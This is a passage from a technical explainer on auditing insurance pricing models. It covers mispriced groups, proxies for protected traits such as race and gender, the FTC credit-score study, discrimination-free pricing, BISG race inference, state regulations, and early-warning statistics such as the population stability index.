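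A milder form of this happens whenever a group is mispriced. Overcharged customers tend to leave, so the insurer has fewer claims that would show the overcharge, while an undercharged group grows and costs the insurer more each year. An insurer can predict some of this. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) uses double-lift charts to compare a proposed price with the current one, and checks the actual claims of the groups whose price would fall, since the new price would attract them.

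### Random price tests

To measure how price affects who buys, an insurer needs records of similar people who were quoted different prices, and its ordinary records contain few of them. *A Causal Perspective on Loan Pricing* (2023) points out that a lender sees a customer's response only to the one price it offered, which was set under an existing pricing policy. *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets* (2021) describes how renewal prices depend on risk, so customers who got a large increase differ from those who didn't. Researchers can match customers who had a similar chance of an increase but got different price changes, though they can only match on recorded characteristics.

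Randomising the quotes solves this problem. The insurer could quote some sports-car owners a price based on an 8% claim rate and the rest a price based on 12%. Both the safer and riskier halves of owners would buy at the lower price, giving an average claim rate of 10%, while only the riskier half would buy at the higher price, and they would claim at 12%. Unless the price itself changes how people drive, the difference in claim rates must come from who bought. Detecting it reliably would take about 3,400 car-years at each price, and at £3,000 a claim the insurer would lose about £204,000 on the lower-priced policies.

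Data from one such test can answer many later questions. Günther, Semenovich and Wüthrich (2026), in *Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation*, propose randomising prices for one period and then evaluating any number of candidate pricing rules on the same data. Their starting point is a weighted average:

V = (1/n) × Σ Rᵢ × mᵢ / pᵢ

Here n is the number of quotes and Rᵢ is the revenue or profit from quote i. The indicator mᵢ is 1 if the customer got the price the candidate rule would have chosen and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the chance of getting that price. If three prices are equally likely, about a third of the quotes match, and each match counts three times. The average is unbiased as long as every price the candidate rule might choose had some chance of being quoted.

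The method discards two thirds of the quotes, so its estimate is noisy. Günther and colleagues reduce the noise by also using quotes at nearby prices, assuming that the average outcome varies smoothly with price. This worked in their experiments, but those used artificial travel insurance data. The method is also designed to find profitable prices, so an insurer looking for a failed proxy would have to measure claims instead of profit. Even then, it would learn only how customers respond to price, because nobody randomised the purchase date or the type of car.

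Random price tests pose a serious legal problem. In a letter to Washington State's regulator, Watkins (2021) cites the state's definition of unfair discrimination as charging different rates to customers "having substantially like risk, exposure, and expenses". A random price test does this deliberately. Offering only random discounts would protect customers from paying extra, but it might still meet the definition, because customers without the discount would pay more than others with the same risk.

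Randomized price tests raise a fairness objection even where the law allows them. Drivers who must buy insurance can't meaningfully opt out, and the insurer gets most of the benefit from what it learns. Keeping the price range narrow makes a test easier to defend but also makes the effect harder to detect. Introducing an overdue price change in some regions before others may be a more acceptable compromise, though regions differ in ways that random assignment would even out.

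### Errors that cancel out

Two variables that no longer predict claims can mask each other's pricing errors. Another motor insurer gives early buyers 20% off and charges people who park on the street 25% more. Both variables once predicted claims, but now all customers have the same 8% claim rate. Most early buyers park on the street, so for them the discount and the surcharge cancel exactly (0.80 × 1.25 = 1).

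| | Car-years | Actual / expected claims | A/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, street | 16,000 | 1,280 / 1,280 | 1.00 |
| Early, garage | 4,000 | 320 / 256 | 1.25 |
| Late, street | 4,000 | 320 / 400 | 0.80 |
| Late, garage | 76,000 | 6,080 / 6,080 | 1.00 |
| All early buyers | 20,000 | 1,600 / 1,536 | 1.04 |
| All street parkers | 20,000 | 1,600 / 1,680 | 0.95 |
| Whole book | 100,000 | 8,000 / 8,016 | 1.00 |

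Checking one variable at a time gives 1.04 and 0.95, and most people would dismiss either. Splitting by both variables shows errors of 25% and 20%, each four standard deviations from the prediction. Refitting the model on recent claims would also remove both relativities. Three or four errors can cancel in more complicated ways, and the cells that would reveal them may then be too small to test.

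Errors that cancel out still matter, because the total is right only for the present mix of customers. If an advertising campaign brought in another 20,000 early buyers with garages, the insurer would undercharge every one of them.

According to the Insurance Research Council (2025), falling claim frequency offset rising severity in US motor insurance, so average claim costs stayed roughly unchanged during the first half of the period it studied. An insurer that modelled only the pure premium could have missed both trends. Frequency then levelled off while severity rose faster, and by 2022 average costs for nearly every type of cover were above their 2019 level.

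### Variables that always move together

If two inputs always have the same value, no amount of claims data can separate them. With x₁ = x₂ on every policy, a GLM's sum contains:

β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ = (β₁ + β₂)x₁

If two inputs always have the same value in the claims data, weights of 0.3 and 0, 0 and 0.3, or 5 and −4.7 all give the same prices and the same fit. One input could be a cause of claims and the other a stand-in for it, but no test on that data could tell which is which. The choice of weights matters only when the inputs start to differ, and by then the insurer has already set its prices.

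The effects of two nearly duplicate inputs are almost as hard to separate as those of exact duplicates. In an ordinary linear model with two inputs whose correlation is ρ, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if the inputs were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.95, it takes about ten times as many claims to estimate each weight with the same precision.

The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Property damage liability* (2022) gives four-door microcars the highest claim frequency of any class of car in the United States, at 182 where the average is 100. The class contains one model, the Mitsubishi Mirage, which had no front automatic emergency braking until the 2021 model year. The high frequency could reflect the car's size, the lack of automatic braking in earlier model years, the people who buy it or how far they drive, and the figure alone doesn't show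 which. Small sports cars had the lowest frequency, at 51, and the institute suggests that this may be because their owners drive them less.

Automatic braking became standard on the Mirage in 2021, so comparing older and newer cars could separate its effect from that of the car's size. An index of 182 corresponds to about 3.6 claims per 100 car-years. Even if the older cars' claim frequency were known exactly, detecting a 20% fall would take about 4,000 car-years of data on the newer cars, which few insurers are likely to have.

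Pooled industry data helps because it can contain combinations of characteristics that one insurer's book lacks. *Auto insurance*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, lists comparisons that the institute's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, can make with claims from many insurers. They include cars with and without a safety feature, losses before and after a policy change, and similar states with different laws. But if every insurer refuses to cover homes with flat roofs, the pool has no flat roofs either. Some variables are also correlated in every insurer's data, so pooling cannot separate their effects.

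When pooling can't separate two variables, modellers often pick one. *Examining Auto Loss Trends through the COVID Pandemic* (Richardson and Hartman, 2022) uses prices for used cars, rental cars and replacement parts to predict claim costs, but only one at a time because the three rose together so closely. Rental prices usually worked best for collision claims, even though parts prices seem a more obvious cause of large repair bills. The paper sensibly treats these prices as stand-ins for broader market conditions.

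### What ends up in the record as a claim

Claims data include only losses that somebody reported and the insurer agreed to record. In the United States, property damage claims, which roughly track accidents, fell from 4.94 to 4.13 per 100 insured cars between 1980 and 2000, while injury claims rose from 0.88 to 1.11 (Insurance Journal, 2002). The number of injury claims per 100 damage claims therefore rose from 18 to 27. The Insurance Research Council, which did the study, took this as a sign that people had become more willing to claim. A variable that predicts injury claims may therefore predict readiness to call a lawyer at least as well as it predicts bad driving.

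Deductibles, the part of a loss that customers pay themselves, also keep some losses out of the claims record. If two groups of customers each have five crashes, costing £300, £600, £900, £2,000 and £6,000, the group with a £250 deductible can make five claims and the group with a £1,000 deductible can make only two. If wealthier people choose higher deductibles and the model leaves the deductible out, any sign of wealth will look like a sign of careful driving.

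The insurer can correct this by counting only crashes that cost more than £1,000 in both groups, which leaves two in each. But this discards a lot of evidence. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Distribution of collision claims by claim size, 2018 calendar year* (2019) shows that nearly half of US collision claims cost less than $3,000, even without counting the claims that deductibles had already kept out.

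The amount of fraud in claims data depends partly on where investigators look. If 10% of claims are fraudulent everywhere, but investigators examine half the claims in one district and a tenth of those in another, they will find fraud in 5% of the first district's claims and 1% of the second's. An insurer using a model fitted to those results would send even more investigators to the first district. If the insurer also removes proven frauds from its claims data, the heavily checked district will show slightly lower costs and perhaps get a lower price. Checking a small random sample of claims in every district would show that the true fraud rates are equal. Claims files also usually lack race and other protected traits, so they can't directly show which groups these errors affect.

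### The pandemic years

In spring 2020, American drivers stayed at home, and the link between almost every motor rating factor and claims changed at once. Claims Journal (2021) reported that collision and liability claims for the year were 24% below 2019. GEICO, one of the largest US motor insurers, had 23–24% fewer collision claims (CollisionWeek, 2021). Much of the fall soon reversed. GEICO's collision frequency rose more than 20% in 2021 (Carrier Management, 2022). CollisionWeek (2022) reported that third-quarter collision claims across the industry were nearly 21% above the year before but still more than 4% below 2019. Total losses were over 25% above 2019, which implies that the average claim cost about 30% more.

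The Canadian insurer Intact estimated that its customers drove about 20% less in 2020, but its motor claims fell only about 10% (Canadian Underwriter, 2021). One reason was that nearly two thirds of its claims were for liability and accident benefits, which take a long time to settle.

A year like this can easily hide a failed proxy. If all claims fall by 24%, a group that the insurer underprices by 20% has an A/E of 0.76 × 1.20, or 0.91, and looks profitable. Dividing by everyone else's A/E recovers the 1.20, but only if everyone cut their driving equally. If the underpriced group were mostly office workers whose claims fell by 35%, its A/E would be 0.78, so close to everyone else's 0.76 that the comparison would show almost no underpricing.

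The American Academy of Actuaries' *Considerations for Handling Auto Insurance Data in the Era of COVID-19* (2021) accepts leaving out 2020 data. Otherwise, actuaries could adjust the claims or trends separately for each type of cover, so that a temporary fall isn't built into future prices. It suggests that small insurers look at industry data and warns against overreacting. Richardson and Hartman instead made two sets of projections, one using driving and prices from before the pandemic and the other using values from during it. Their model still could not reproduce the sharpest falls.

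Leaving 2020 out is reasonable when setting the overall price level, but it loses a rare chance to separate variables. If living in a distant suburb predicted claims only because of a long commute, the relativity for that suburb should have moved towards 1 when offices closed. An insurer that still has its 2020 data could check this for every factor it suspects of being a proxy for mileage.

US insurers also use credit-based insurance scores, which predict claims from people's borrowing records. Under the CARES Act, a federal relief law, lenders that agreed to let borrowers pause payments had to keep reporting them as current. *What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (2021), published by the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, found that ordinary credit scores rose by an average of 14 points for mortgage borrowers who paused payments and 7 for those who didn't. Subprime mortgage borrowers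 gained 57. The article warned that scores might be less informative for lenders for a while.

Washington's insurance commissioner banned credit-based insurance scores in March 2021, arguing that nobody could assume they still worked without data showing it. Watkins, an actuary at the consultancy Milliman hired by the insurers' trade body NAMIC, replied that the commissioner had produced no study showing that they had stopped working. The median of one motor insurance score had risen from 690 at the end of 2019 to 699 by the third quarter of 2020, a little faster than before. More importantly, the data firm LexisNexis compared claim costs across score bands for nearly 20% of the state's drivers, and the relativities looked much the same before and during the pandemic.

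That comparison is the right kind of evidence because dividing one band's figure by another's cancels out a general fall in driving. But it covers only one motor score and came from the company that sells that score. It could also miss a small dilution. If drivers with a claim frequency of 9% moved up to make up 5% of a band that normally claims at 6%, the band's frequency would rise to only 6.15%, and detecting that rise would take about 10,000 expected claims. The scores probably held up reasonably well, but the evidence is weaker for those the comparison didn't cover.

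The courts didn't settle the question. The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner (2022) reports that a judge found the commissioner had exceeded his authority, because a state statute specifically dealt with credit scoring, and that the commissioner did not appeal.

### Wildfires, floods and other rare disasters

Home insurers use scores that rate each address's risk of wildfire or flood. These scores are the hardest inputs to test, because the losses are rare and many happen at once. In November 2018 the Camp Fire destroyed more than 18,000 buildings in and around Paradise, California. An insurer with hundreds of customers there received hundreds of claims, but they were evidence from only one fire.

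If an insurer covers 10,000 homes with high wildfire scores, each with a 0.2% chance of burning in a year, it should expect 20 burnt homes a year. That is as many losses as in the commercial segment, where a 20% excess took eight years to detect. But if each fire destroys 100 of the insurer's homes, detecting the same excess would take 825 years because the losses are clustered.

Five years without a fire is weak evidence that the score is accurate. The insurer expects one fire every five years, so it has a 37% chance of seeing none in that time. The chance would still be 14% if the true risk were twice what the score predicted. A bad record is no easier to interpret, because wooden decks can seem to predict fire and detached houses can seem to attract storm damage.

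Comparing burnt and surviving homes within the same fire can show whether roofs or vents matter once flames arrive, although houses igniting their neighbours complicates the comparison. How often fires will reach the area remains unknown. Pooling claims from ten insurers in the same valley doesn't help with this, because it adds homes but no fires. Pooling claims across many valleys and decades adds fires, but the older ones may reflect a different climate and different buildings.

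Better statistical methods won't make up for the lack of fires in the claims data either, because a book with only two fires contains very little information to extract. Green (2026), in *Inside the AI modeling race reshaping catastrophe risk*, quotes the Milliman actuary Peggy Brinkman saying that new techniques "can extract more value from the same data", but that may be true only of ordinary claims.

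Insurers therefore rely on physical models. A wildfire model can simulate thousands of years of ignitions, wind and spreading flames, count how often each address burns, and estimate the damage. An engineer can remove the brush around a simulated house and rerun the model, an experiment that claims data can't provide. *Microscopic Traffic Models, Accidents, and Insurance Losses* (2022) similarly simulates traffic to generate accidents and claims for autonomous cars, which have little claims history.

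The simulated claims are only as accurate as the assumptions behind them. A model that lets fire spread through brush but not from house to house will underestimate the risk in dense towns, and simulating another million years won't correct the error. Scientists can test some parts of a model separately, for example by burning sample roofs in a laboratory or comparing simulated fires with maps of real ones, including those that burned no insured homes. But the combined result remains largely untested on any one insurer's book. If most insurers in a region buy the same flawed model, they will all undercharge the same towns.

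## Testing whether a rating factor stands in for a protected trait

To find a factor that stands in for a protected trait, an insurer has to join the trait, or an estimate of it, to its claims data. The factor can look fine when the insurer checks it against claims alone, as in the earlier example of an insurer that isn't allowed to price by gender but charges extra for powerful cars.

Suppose the insurer's female and male customers each account for 50,000 car-years, men claim twice as often as women in the same type of car, and a powerful car raises claim frequency by a quarter for both sexes.

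| | Car-years | Actual frequency | Actual / predicted claims | A/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, ordinary car | 40,000 | 4% | 1,600 / 2,133 | 0.75 |
| Women, powerful car | 10,000 | 5% | 500 / 875 | 0.57 |
| Men, ordinary car | 20,000 | 8% | 1,600 / 1,067 | 1.50 |
| Men, powerful car | 30,000 | 10% | 3,000 / 2,625 | 1.14 |
| All ordinary cars | 60,000 | 5.33% | 3,200 / 3,200 | 1.00 |
| All powerful cars | 40,000 | 8.75% | 3,500 / 3,500 | 1.00 |

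Without gender, the model prices ordinary cars at 5.33% and powerful cars at 8.75%, a 64% surcharge. The A/E is 1.00 for both types of car. The errors appear only in the first four rows, which the insurer can't calculate without knowing its customers' gender.

### Adding the trait to the model

The usual test fits the claims model twice, first without the trait and then with it:

ln μ = β₀ + φW + γX

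ln μ = β₀′ + φ′W + γ′X + κA

Here W is the suspect factor, X is the other rating factors and A is the protected trait. If W was standing in for A, its coefficient changes from φ to φ′ when the second model adds a term for A. The insurer uses the second model only for this comparison, not to set prices.

In the example, the coefficient falls by 55%, from φ = ln 1.64 ≈ 0.495 to φ′ = ln 1.25 ≈ 0.223. The surcharge for a powerful car drops from 64% to 25%, because the other 39 percentage points were a charge for the driver being more likely to be a man.

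As with the refits in a model review, the coefficient moves noticeably only if the trait matters for claims and overlaps with the factor. A simpler check is to see how well the rating factors predict the trait. For instance, knowing that a car is powerful raises the chance that its driver is male from 50% to 75%. But as *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* points out, this shows only that the factor could act as a proxy. The check doesn't measure how much of the price depends on it.

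### The FTC's study of credit scores

In 2003 the US Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, to find out whether credit-based insurance scores act as a proxy for race and other traits. The full sample in the FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) had 1.4 million policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001, from five motor insurers with 27% of the market. The FTC took race and ethnicity largely from Social Security records. It didn't have personal incomes, so it used the median income of each customer's neighbourhood.

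Scores differed a lot between groups. Of the African American customers, 26% had scores in the lowest tenth and 3% in the highest. The scores also predicted claims. The FTC controlled for factors such as age and driving history and found that insurers paid 1.7 times as much in property damage claims for customers in the lowest tenth as for those in the highest.

The FTC first checked whether scores predicted claims within each racial and ethnic group. They did, which meant scores were not acting only as a stand-in for race, though the results for minority groups were noisy. The FTC then checked whether claims differed between groups when scores were left out. Insurers paid 48% more in bodily injury claims and 43% more in collision claims for African American customers than for otherwise similar non-Hispanic white customers. They paid no more in property damage claims, so scores could gain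 almost no predictive power there by standing in for race.

Finally, the FTC added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to the model. The table compares the cost of the lowest tenth of scores with that of the highest tenth. The last column shows the change as a share of the coefficient.

| Cover | Relative cost without the traits | With the traits | Coefficient lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury liability | 2.20 | 2.10 | 6% |
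| Collision | 2.03 | 1.93 | 7% |
| Comprehensive (theft, fire, hail) | 1.95 | 1.74 | 17% |

For property damage, the relative cost of the lowest tenth didn't fall. The comprehensive figure may be too high. The FTC based its measure of local risk on property damage claims, which were a poor guide to theft, so race may have stood in for differences in theft between neighbourhoods.

The FTC also found that using scores raised the average predicted cost of African American customers by 10% and of Hispanic customers by 4.2%. When it used the score effects from the model that included the traits, the increases were 8.9% and 3.5%. The FTC took the differences, 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points, as the size of the proxy effect and called it small. Several ordinary rating factors, such as how long a customer had been with the insurer, had proxy effects of similar proportions.

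beSpacific's *FTC Releases Report on Effects of Credit-Based Insurance Scores* lists a dissent by Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour. The Honolulu Advertiser reported that consumer groups complained that insurers had chosen the data, and compared this to studying the health effects of smoking with data picked by the tobacco industry. The study is now useful mainly for its method. The policies in its data are about 25 years old, and it tested a single score in a GLM, whereas a boosted-tree model can combine many inputs into a much better guess at someone's race.

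### Testing prices instead of claims

Researchers outside insurance companies rarely have claims data, so they often run the test on quoted prices. In the car example, an auditor who regressed the insurer's price on the type of car would get a surcharge of 64%. Adding gender would leave it at exactly 64%, because the insurer calculated the price from the car alone. A test on prices shows a shift only if the auditor lacks some of the insurer's inputs or fits the wrong formula to them.

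*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* reports such a test on quotes from 34 Illinois motor insurers for the same 30-year-old teacher in 923 ZIP codes. The researchers regressed the premium on the average claim cost in each ZIP code, then added a marker for ZIP codes where at least half the residents were not white. The coefficient on claim cost changed by more than 10% for 16 of the insurers, and by 22% at most. The researchers chose the 10% threshold themselves. By that standard, only the result for comprehensive coverage in the FTC's study would indicate a proxy.

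The paper mainly corrects the usual formula for the margin of error, which treats the two regressions as independent even though both use the same prices and their errors largely cancel in the difference. The correction made the standard error 92% smaller on average, so that one insurer's 12.5% shift was 15.7 standard errors instead of 1.3. The old formula would have flagged no insurers. An insurer with claims data can avoid the formula by resampling its policies, refitting both models and recording the shift each time, much as the FTC did with 500 resamples.

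The same data showed premiums $34 to $158 a year higher in mostly minority ZIP codes, after controlling for claim costs and for whether the ZIP code was in Chicago. This is evidence of a gap in quoted premiums, but weaker evidence of what caused it, because the claim costs were averages across all insurers from 2012 to 2014 and the quotes were from 2017. The industry also disputed that those averages reflect each insurer's own risk.

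### The discrimination-free price

If the test finds a proxy, the insurer could drop the factor, but powerful cars really do have more claims. Dropping only the trait is what caused the problem. A model without gender in effect averages the claim frequencies of women and men, weighted by who drives each type of car:

μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

Here μ(x, d) is the prediction for someone with rating factors x and trait d, and P(d | x) is the share of people with those factors who have that trait. Three quarters of powerful cars have male drivers, so their price is 75% × 10% + 25% × 5%, or 8.75%. For ordinary cars, the weights are one third for men and two thirds for women, which gives 5.33%. The price rises with engine power partly because the share of male drivers rises too.

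Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich proposed a remedy in 2022, which they called the discrimination-free price. The insurer fits a model that includes the trait, then averages its predictions with the same weights for every customer:

h(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P*(d)

The weights P*(d) are usually each group's share of the whole book (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026, *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*). With half the weight on each gender, the claim rate used for pricing is 6% for ordinary cars and 7.5% for powerful ones, so the 25% surcharge reflects only the engine's effect on claims. At £3,000 a claim, a woman with a powerful car would pay a pure premium of £225 instead of £262.50. Her own expected cost is £150, but charging her that would mean pricing by gender.

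The new prices predict 6,600 claims and the book produces 6,700, so the insurer has to raise every price by about 1.5%. More awkwardly, the prices will fail the monitoring tests. Before that adjustment, powerful cars have an A/E of 3,500/3,000, or 1.17, and ordinary cars 3,200/3,600, or 0.89. An analyst who didn't know why could easily try to correct this by refitting the model without gender, which would bring back the 64% surcharge. The insurer should record that the gap is deliberate and check claims against the predictions that include gender.

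Competition is also a problem. A rival that only drops gender can offer owners of ordinary cars a price based on 5.33% instead of 6%. The more careful insurer is then left with a growing share of powerful cars, which it insures at too low a price. A rule that applied to every insurer would prevent this.

The method also needs the trait for enough customers to fit the model, and the insurer may not be allowed to hold that data. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party fit the model. The insurer sends claims and transformed rating factors to the third party, which combines them with a deliberately scrambled version of the trait. For example, customers might answer truthfully four times out of five and otherwise pick an answer at random. Nobody could be sure of any one person's trait, but the third party could correct the averages if it knew how often people answered at random.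 The paper also develops a method for when that rate is unknown. Collecting scrambled answers seems more promising than guessing the trait, but customers have to be willing to answer.

### Guessing race from names and addresses

US insurers seldom know their customers' race, so many audits infer it. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with the share r of people with a surname s who belong to each group, then updates it for the area g where the person lives:

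P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r)

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and a neighbourhood contains 0.4% of a state's Black residents but only 0.1% of its White ones. Someone with that surname who lives there has a 73% chance of being Black, calculated as 0.4 × 0.4 / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1). A newer version, BIFSG, also multiplies in the first name. Both versions assume that, within a racial group, names are unrelated to where people live. That often isn't true, since relatives with the same surname may live near each other.

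Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested BIFSG on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They assigned each voter the race that BIFSG rated most likely. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black. But of the voters who had reported being Black, BIFSG labelled only 65% correctly and mislabelled 32% as White.

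Errors in inferred race labels can both narrow and widen the estimated price gap. Xin and colleagues used average motor premiums for each voter's ZIP code, age and gender, and found that Black voters faced prices $2.66 a month higher than White voters did. Mislabelling should shrink that gap to $1.71, because many people labelled Black are White and some people labelled White are Black, but they measured a gap of $3.42 using the inferred labels.

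The Black gap grew because BIFSG's errors were related to address, which also affects premiums. BIFSG is more likely to label people Black if they live in a mostly Black area. The Hispanic gap shrank slightly, from $3.55 to $3.32. Address may have a smaller effect in an insurer's own data, because the premiums in this test ignored individual differences such as credit and driving record. But an auditor with only inferred race couldn't tell whether the measured gap overstated or understated the true one.

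Errors in the protected-trait labels can also cause the coefficient-shift test to miss a proxy. If a fifth of the gender labels in the car example were wrong at random, adding them to the claims model would reduce the surcharge for powerful cars from 64% to about 50%, instead of the 25% found with correct labels. A reviewer would wrongly conclude that most of the surcharge was due to the engine. The FTC's use of Social Security records is therefore a strength of its study.

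### Fairness tests that disagree

An insurer also has to decide which kind of fairness to test for. Demographic parity requires the same average premium for each group. Conditional demographic parity requires this only among people who match on an approved list of factors. In the car example, the original prices pass the conditional test if the type of car is on that list, because men and women with the same car pay the same. So the conditional test can miss the proxy that the coefficient-shift test finds. The discrimination-free prices also pass the conditional test, but they fail demographic parity because men drive more powerful cars and so would still pay about 10% more on average.

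*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* compared several pricing methods on two sets of motor policies, and none did best on every measure. Removing the part of each rating factor that correlated with gender brought the average premiums of men and women closest together. But it did badly on counterfactual fairness, which measures whether a customer's price would change if their gender were different. A method that adjusted past claims did best on that measure, but left a wider gap between men's and women's average premiums than dropping gender did.

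In one of the datasets, men paid more on average when the model included gender, and women paid more when it didn't. The paper attributes this to the model overcompensating by using age as a proxy. That explanation is doubtful, because a model that inferred gender from age would have lowered the price at ages with many women, since women claimed less. More likely, the women were at riskier ages, which the paper also mentions. A change in average premiums after dropping a trait is therefore, by itself, poor evidence of a proxy.

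### What Colorado and New York require

Colorado's 2021 law SB21-169 forbids insurers to use external consumer data, or models built on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race or other protected traits. External data include credit scores, shopping patterns and telematics, according to Actuarial Review. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended the state's governance rules from life insurers to car and health insurers. Car and health insurers had to comply and file a report by 1 July 2026, and must report every year after that, according to Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI-Related Governance and Risk Management Obligations*.

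The amended regulation refers to quantitative testing requirements that the Division sets, as AAIS's *Colorado Amends 3 CCR 702-10* (2025) notes. But the Division's detailed testing rule dates from September 2023, covers only life insurance, and was still a draft in March 2026, according to Xin and colleagues. Under the draft, a life insurer would do the following every year:

1. Infer each applicant's race or ethnicity with BIFSG.
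2. Regress approvals and premiums on race, controlling for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. Look for gaps that are significant at the 5% level and larger than 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% of the average premium.
4. If there is such a gap, add race to a model of the same outcome that includes the external data, and see which coefficients shift.

Like any test on prices, the last step can miss a strong proxy, because a regression that includes all the insurer's inputs in the right form would show no shift. Testing claims instead would avoid this problem, but life insurers would have to wait many years for enough deaths.

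In June 2024, the American Council of Life Insurers proposed an alternative that would give insurers more freedom to choose control variables and would control for the model's own output. Because it would measure only the gaps that the output doesn't explain, it could catch an underwriter who treats two applicants with the same score differently, but it would miss a proxy used to calculate the score.

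New York's approach is looser. In Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, the state's Department of Financial Services encourages insurers to assess whether their underwriting or pricing has disproportionate adverse effects on protected groups. The department doesn't prescribe a statistical method or expect insurers to collect extra data on protected traits for this purpose, and it lets them infer those traits with accepted methods. Insurers remain responsible for finding and reducing unfair discrimination.

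### Does accuracy justify a rating factor?

Many actuaries hold that a factor is fair if it predicts claims. On this view, a premium should match the customer's expected cost, because otherwise low-risk customers pay for high-risk ones. David Snyder of the American Insurance Association made this argument for credit scores in PropertyCasualty360's *FTC Sees Credit Scoring as Valid Tool* (2007). The FTC's data offer some support. Claims equaled 80% of premiums for African American customers and 81% for Hispanic customers, compared with 62% for non-Hispanic white customers. On average, then, the two minority groups were not overpaying relative to their claims.

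Critics reply that a correlation doesn't justify charging someone more. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) and its allies argued that if insurers don't have to show why a factor is connected to claims, they could price by hair colour. The FTC had found no firm explanation for the link between credit and claims. Consumer Reports' *Credit-based insurance premiums hurt minorities* (2007) objected that drivers with spotless records could pay more just because of their credit score.

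The accuracy argument is weak when the law bars a trait's influence on prices as well as its direct use. In the car example, the 64% surcharge predicts claims better than the 25% one, but only because it brings back part of the effect of gender. Using gender directly would be even more accurate. A legislature that forbids this has already accepted less accurate prices, so accuracy alone can't justify recovering the same information from the engine. If the law bars only the direct use of gender, the actuaries have a much stronger case.

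Removing the proxy effect wouldn't satisfy most of the critics, though. In the FTC's study, removing it would have reduced the increase in African American customers' predicted costs from 10% to 8.9%. The remaining increase came from differences in credit history that predicted claims within each group. Better data on race wouldn't settle whether the law should let insurers charge for those differences.

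## Signals that come before claims are complete

Even with 20,000 cars in the group, an insurer needs about seven weeks of claims to detect that early buyers cost 20% more than their price assumes. Most groups are much smaller. But the insurer has other data long before then, including quotes, driving records and the first phone calls after a crash. These signals don't measure the final cost of claims, so they usually justify an investigation before a new price. Insurers seldom publish how often such signals are wrong, so most of the error rates below come from arithmetic or from data outside insurance.

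### The mix of quotes and sales

An insurer records a quote before it sells the policy. In *Intelligent Monitoring*, a set of slides from the pricing-software firm Earnix, Lawyer and Wright (2022) recommend tracking changes in the mix of customers along with the conversion rate, the share of quotes that customers accept. In one of their examples, 71% of customers accept, against a target of 68%. A change in which customers ask for quotes explains 2.5 percentage points of the gap, and a change in how similar customers respond explains the other 0.5.

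Conversion, the share of quotes that customers accept, is a weak signal of a failed proxy. If more early buyers accept their quotes, ordinary drivers may have learned about the discount, or a rival may just have raised its prices. Lawyer and Wright also warn that deliberate subsidies cause false alarms, so an insurer that knowingly undercharges owners of new cars will keep getting alerts about them.

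An insurer can see a change in its mix of customers immediately in quotes and new sales, but only gradually in the policies in force. If early buyers jump from 8% to 20% of sales overnight and policies last a year, early buyers will hold only 14% of the policies in force six months later.

### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) condenses a change in mix into one number. The analyst divides customers into bands and compares each band's old share, eᵢ, with its new share, aᵢ:

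PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

A band adds nothing if its share is unchanged and a positive amount if it has grown or shrunk. For the early-buyer book the two terms are:

- Early buyers: (0.20 − 0.08) × ln(0.20/0.08) = 0.110
- Everyone else: (0.80 − 0.92) × ln(0.80/0.92) = 0.017

The total is 0.127. By convention, analysts treat a total above 0.10 as a warning and one above 0.25 as a major change, so this would be a warning before any claims had arrived.

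The usual thresholds are rules of thumb, and they are rather insensitive here. When early buyers reach 14% of sales, the index is only 0.038, yet 6,000 of the 14,000 early buyers are already ordinary drivers, and the group's claims are 14% above the prediction. The index doesn't pass 0.10 until the share reaches about 18.5%. In small samples, the index is too sensitive. With ten bands and only 100 new policies, chance alone pushes it above 0.10 about a third of the time.

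The index also doesn't measure whether a change is harmful. If the 12,000 new early buyers had all been careful drivers, every price would have been right, but the index would still have been 0.127.

The index's most serious weakness is that it misses a change in how a feature relates to risk if the share of customers with that feature stays the same. Suppose 4,000 careful drivers stop buying early because they let their policies renew automatically, and 4,000 ordinary drivers take their place. Early buyers are still 8% of the book, so the index is zero. But the group now makes 560 claims where the model predicts 480, an A/E of 1.17.

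An analyst can reduce this blind spot by checking whether the mix of customers within the group has changed. In the earlier example, three quarters of careful drivers paid yearly, compared with half of ordinary drivers, so the share of early buyers who pay yearly would fall from 75% to 62.5%. The index for payment method among early buyers would be 0.073, still below the usual threshold, but chance would almost never move the share that far in a group of 8,000. This works only if the insurer records something else that is correlated with carefulness.

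### Answers that change between quotes

On a comparison site, a driver can change an answer and get a new price within seconds. An insurer that keeps every version of a quote can see which answers people change. If the share of customers who move their start date later between quotes rises from 2% to 15%, customers have almost certainly learned that the date affects the price. This is probably the most specific early signal available for early buying, because it records people reacting to the price effect that breaks the link between early buying and claims.

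Customers sometimes edit a quote to correct a typing error or because their plans have changed, so an edit doesn't prove that the price is wrong. Honest corrections to annual mileage should raise the figure about as often as they lower it, so 700 reductions in 1,000 edits would be suspicious. The analyst should count all edited quotes. Customers whose price fell are more likely to buy, so counting only sales would exaggerate the share of reductions.

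Edits to quotes don't reveal every relevant driver, because some read the advice before asking for a first quote and never need to change an answer. An edited answer may also be true. A driver who says 6,000 miles and drives 12,000 has given a false answer, but one who moves the start date has given a true answer that no longer indicates the same thing about the driver.

### Driving and sensor data

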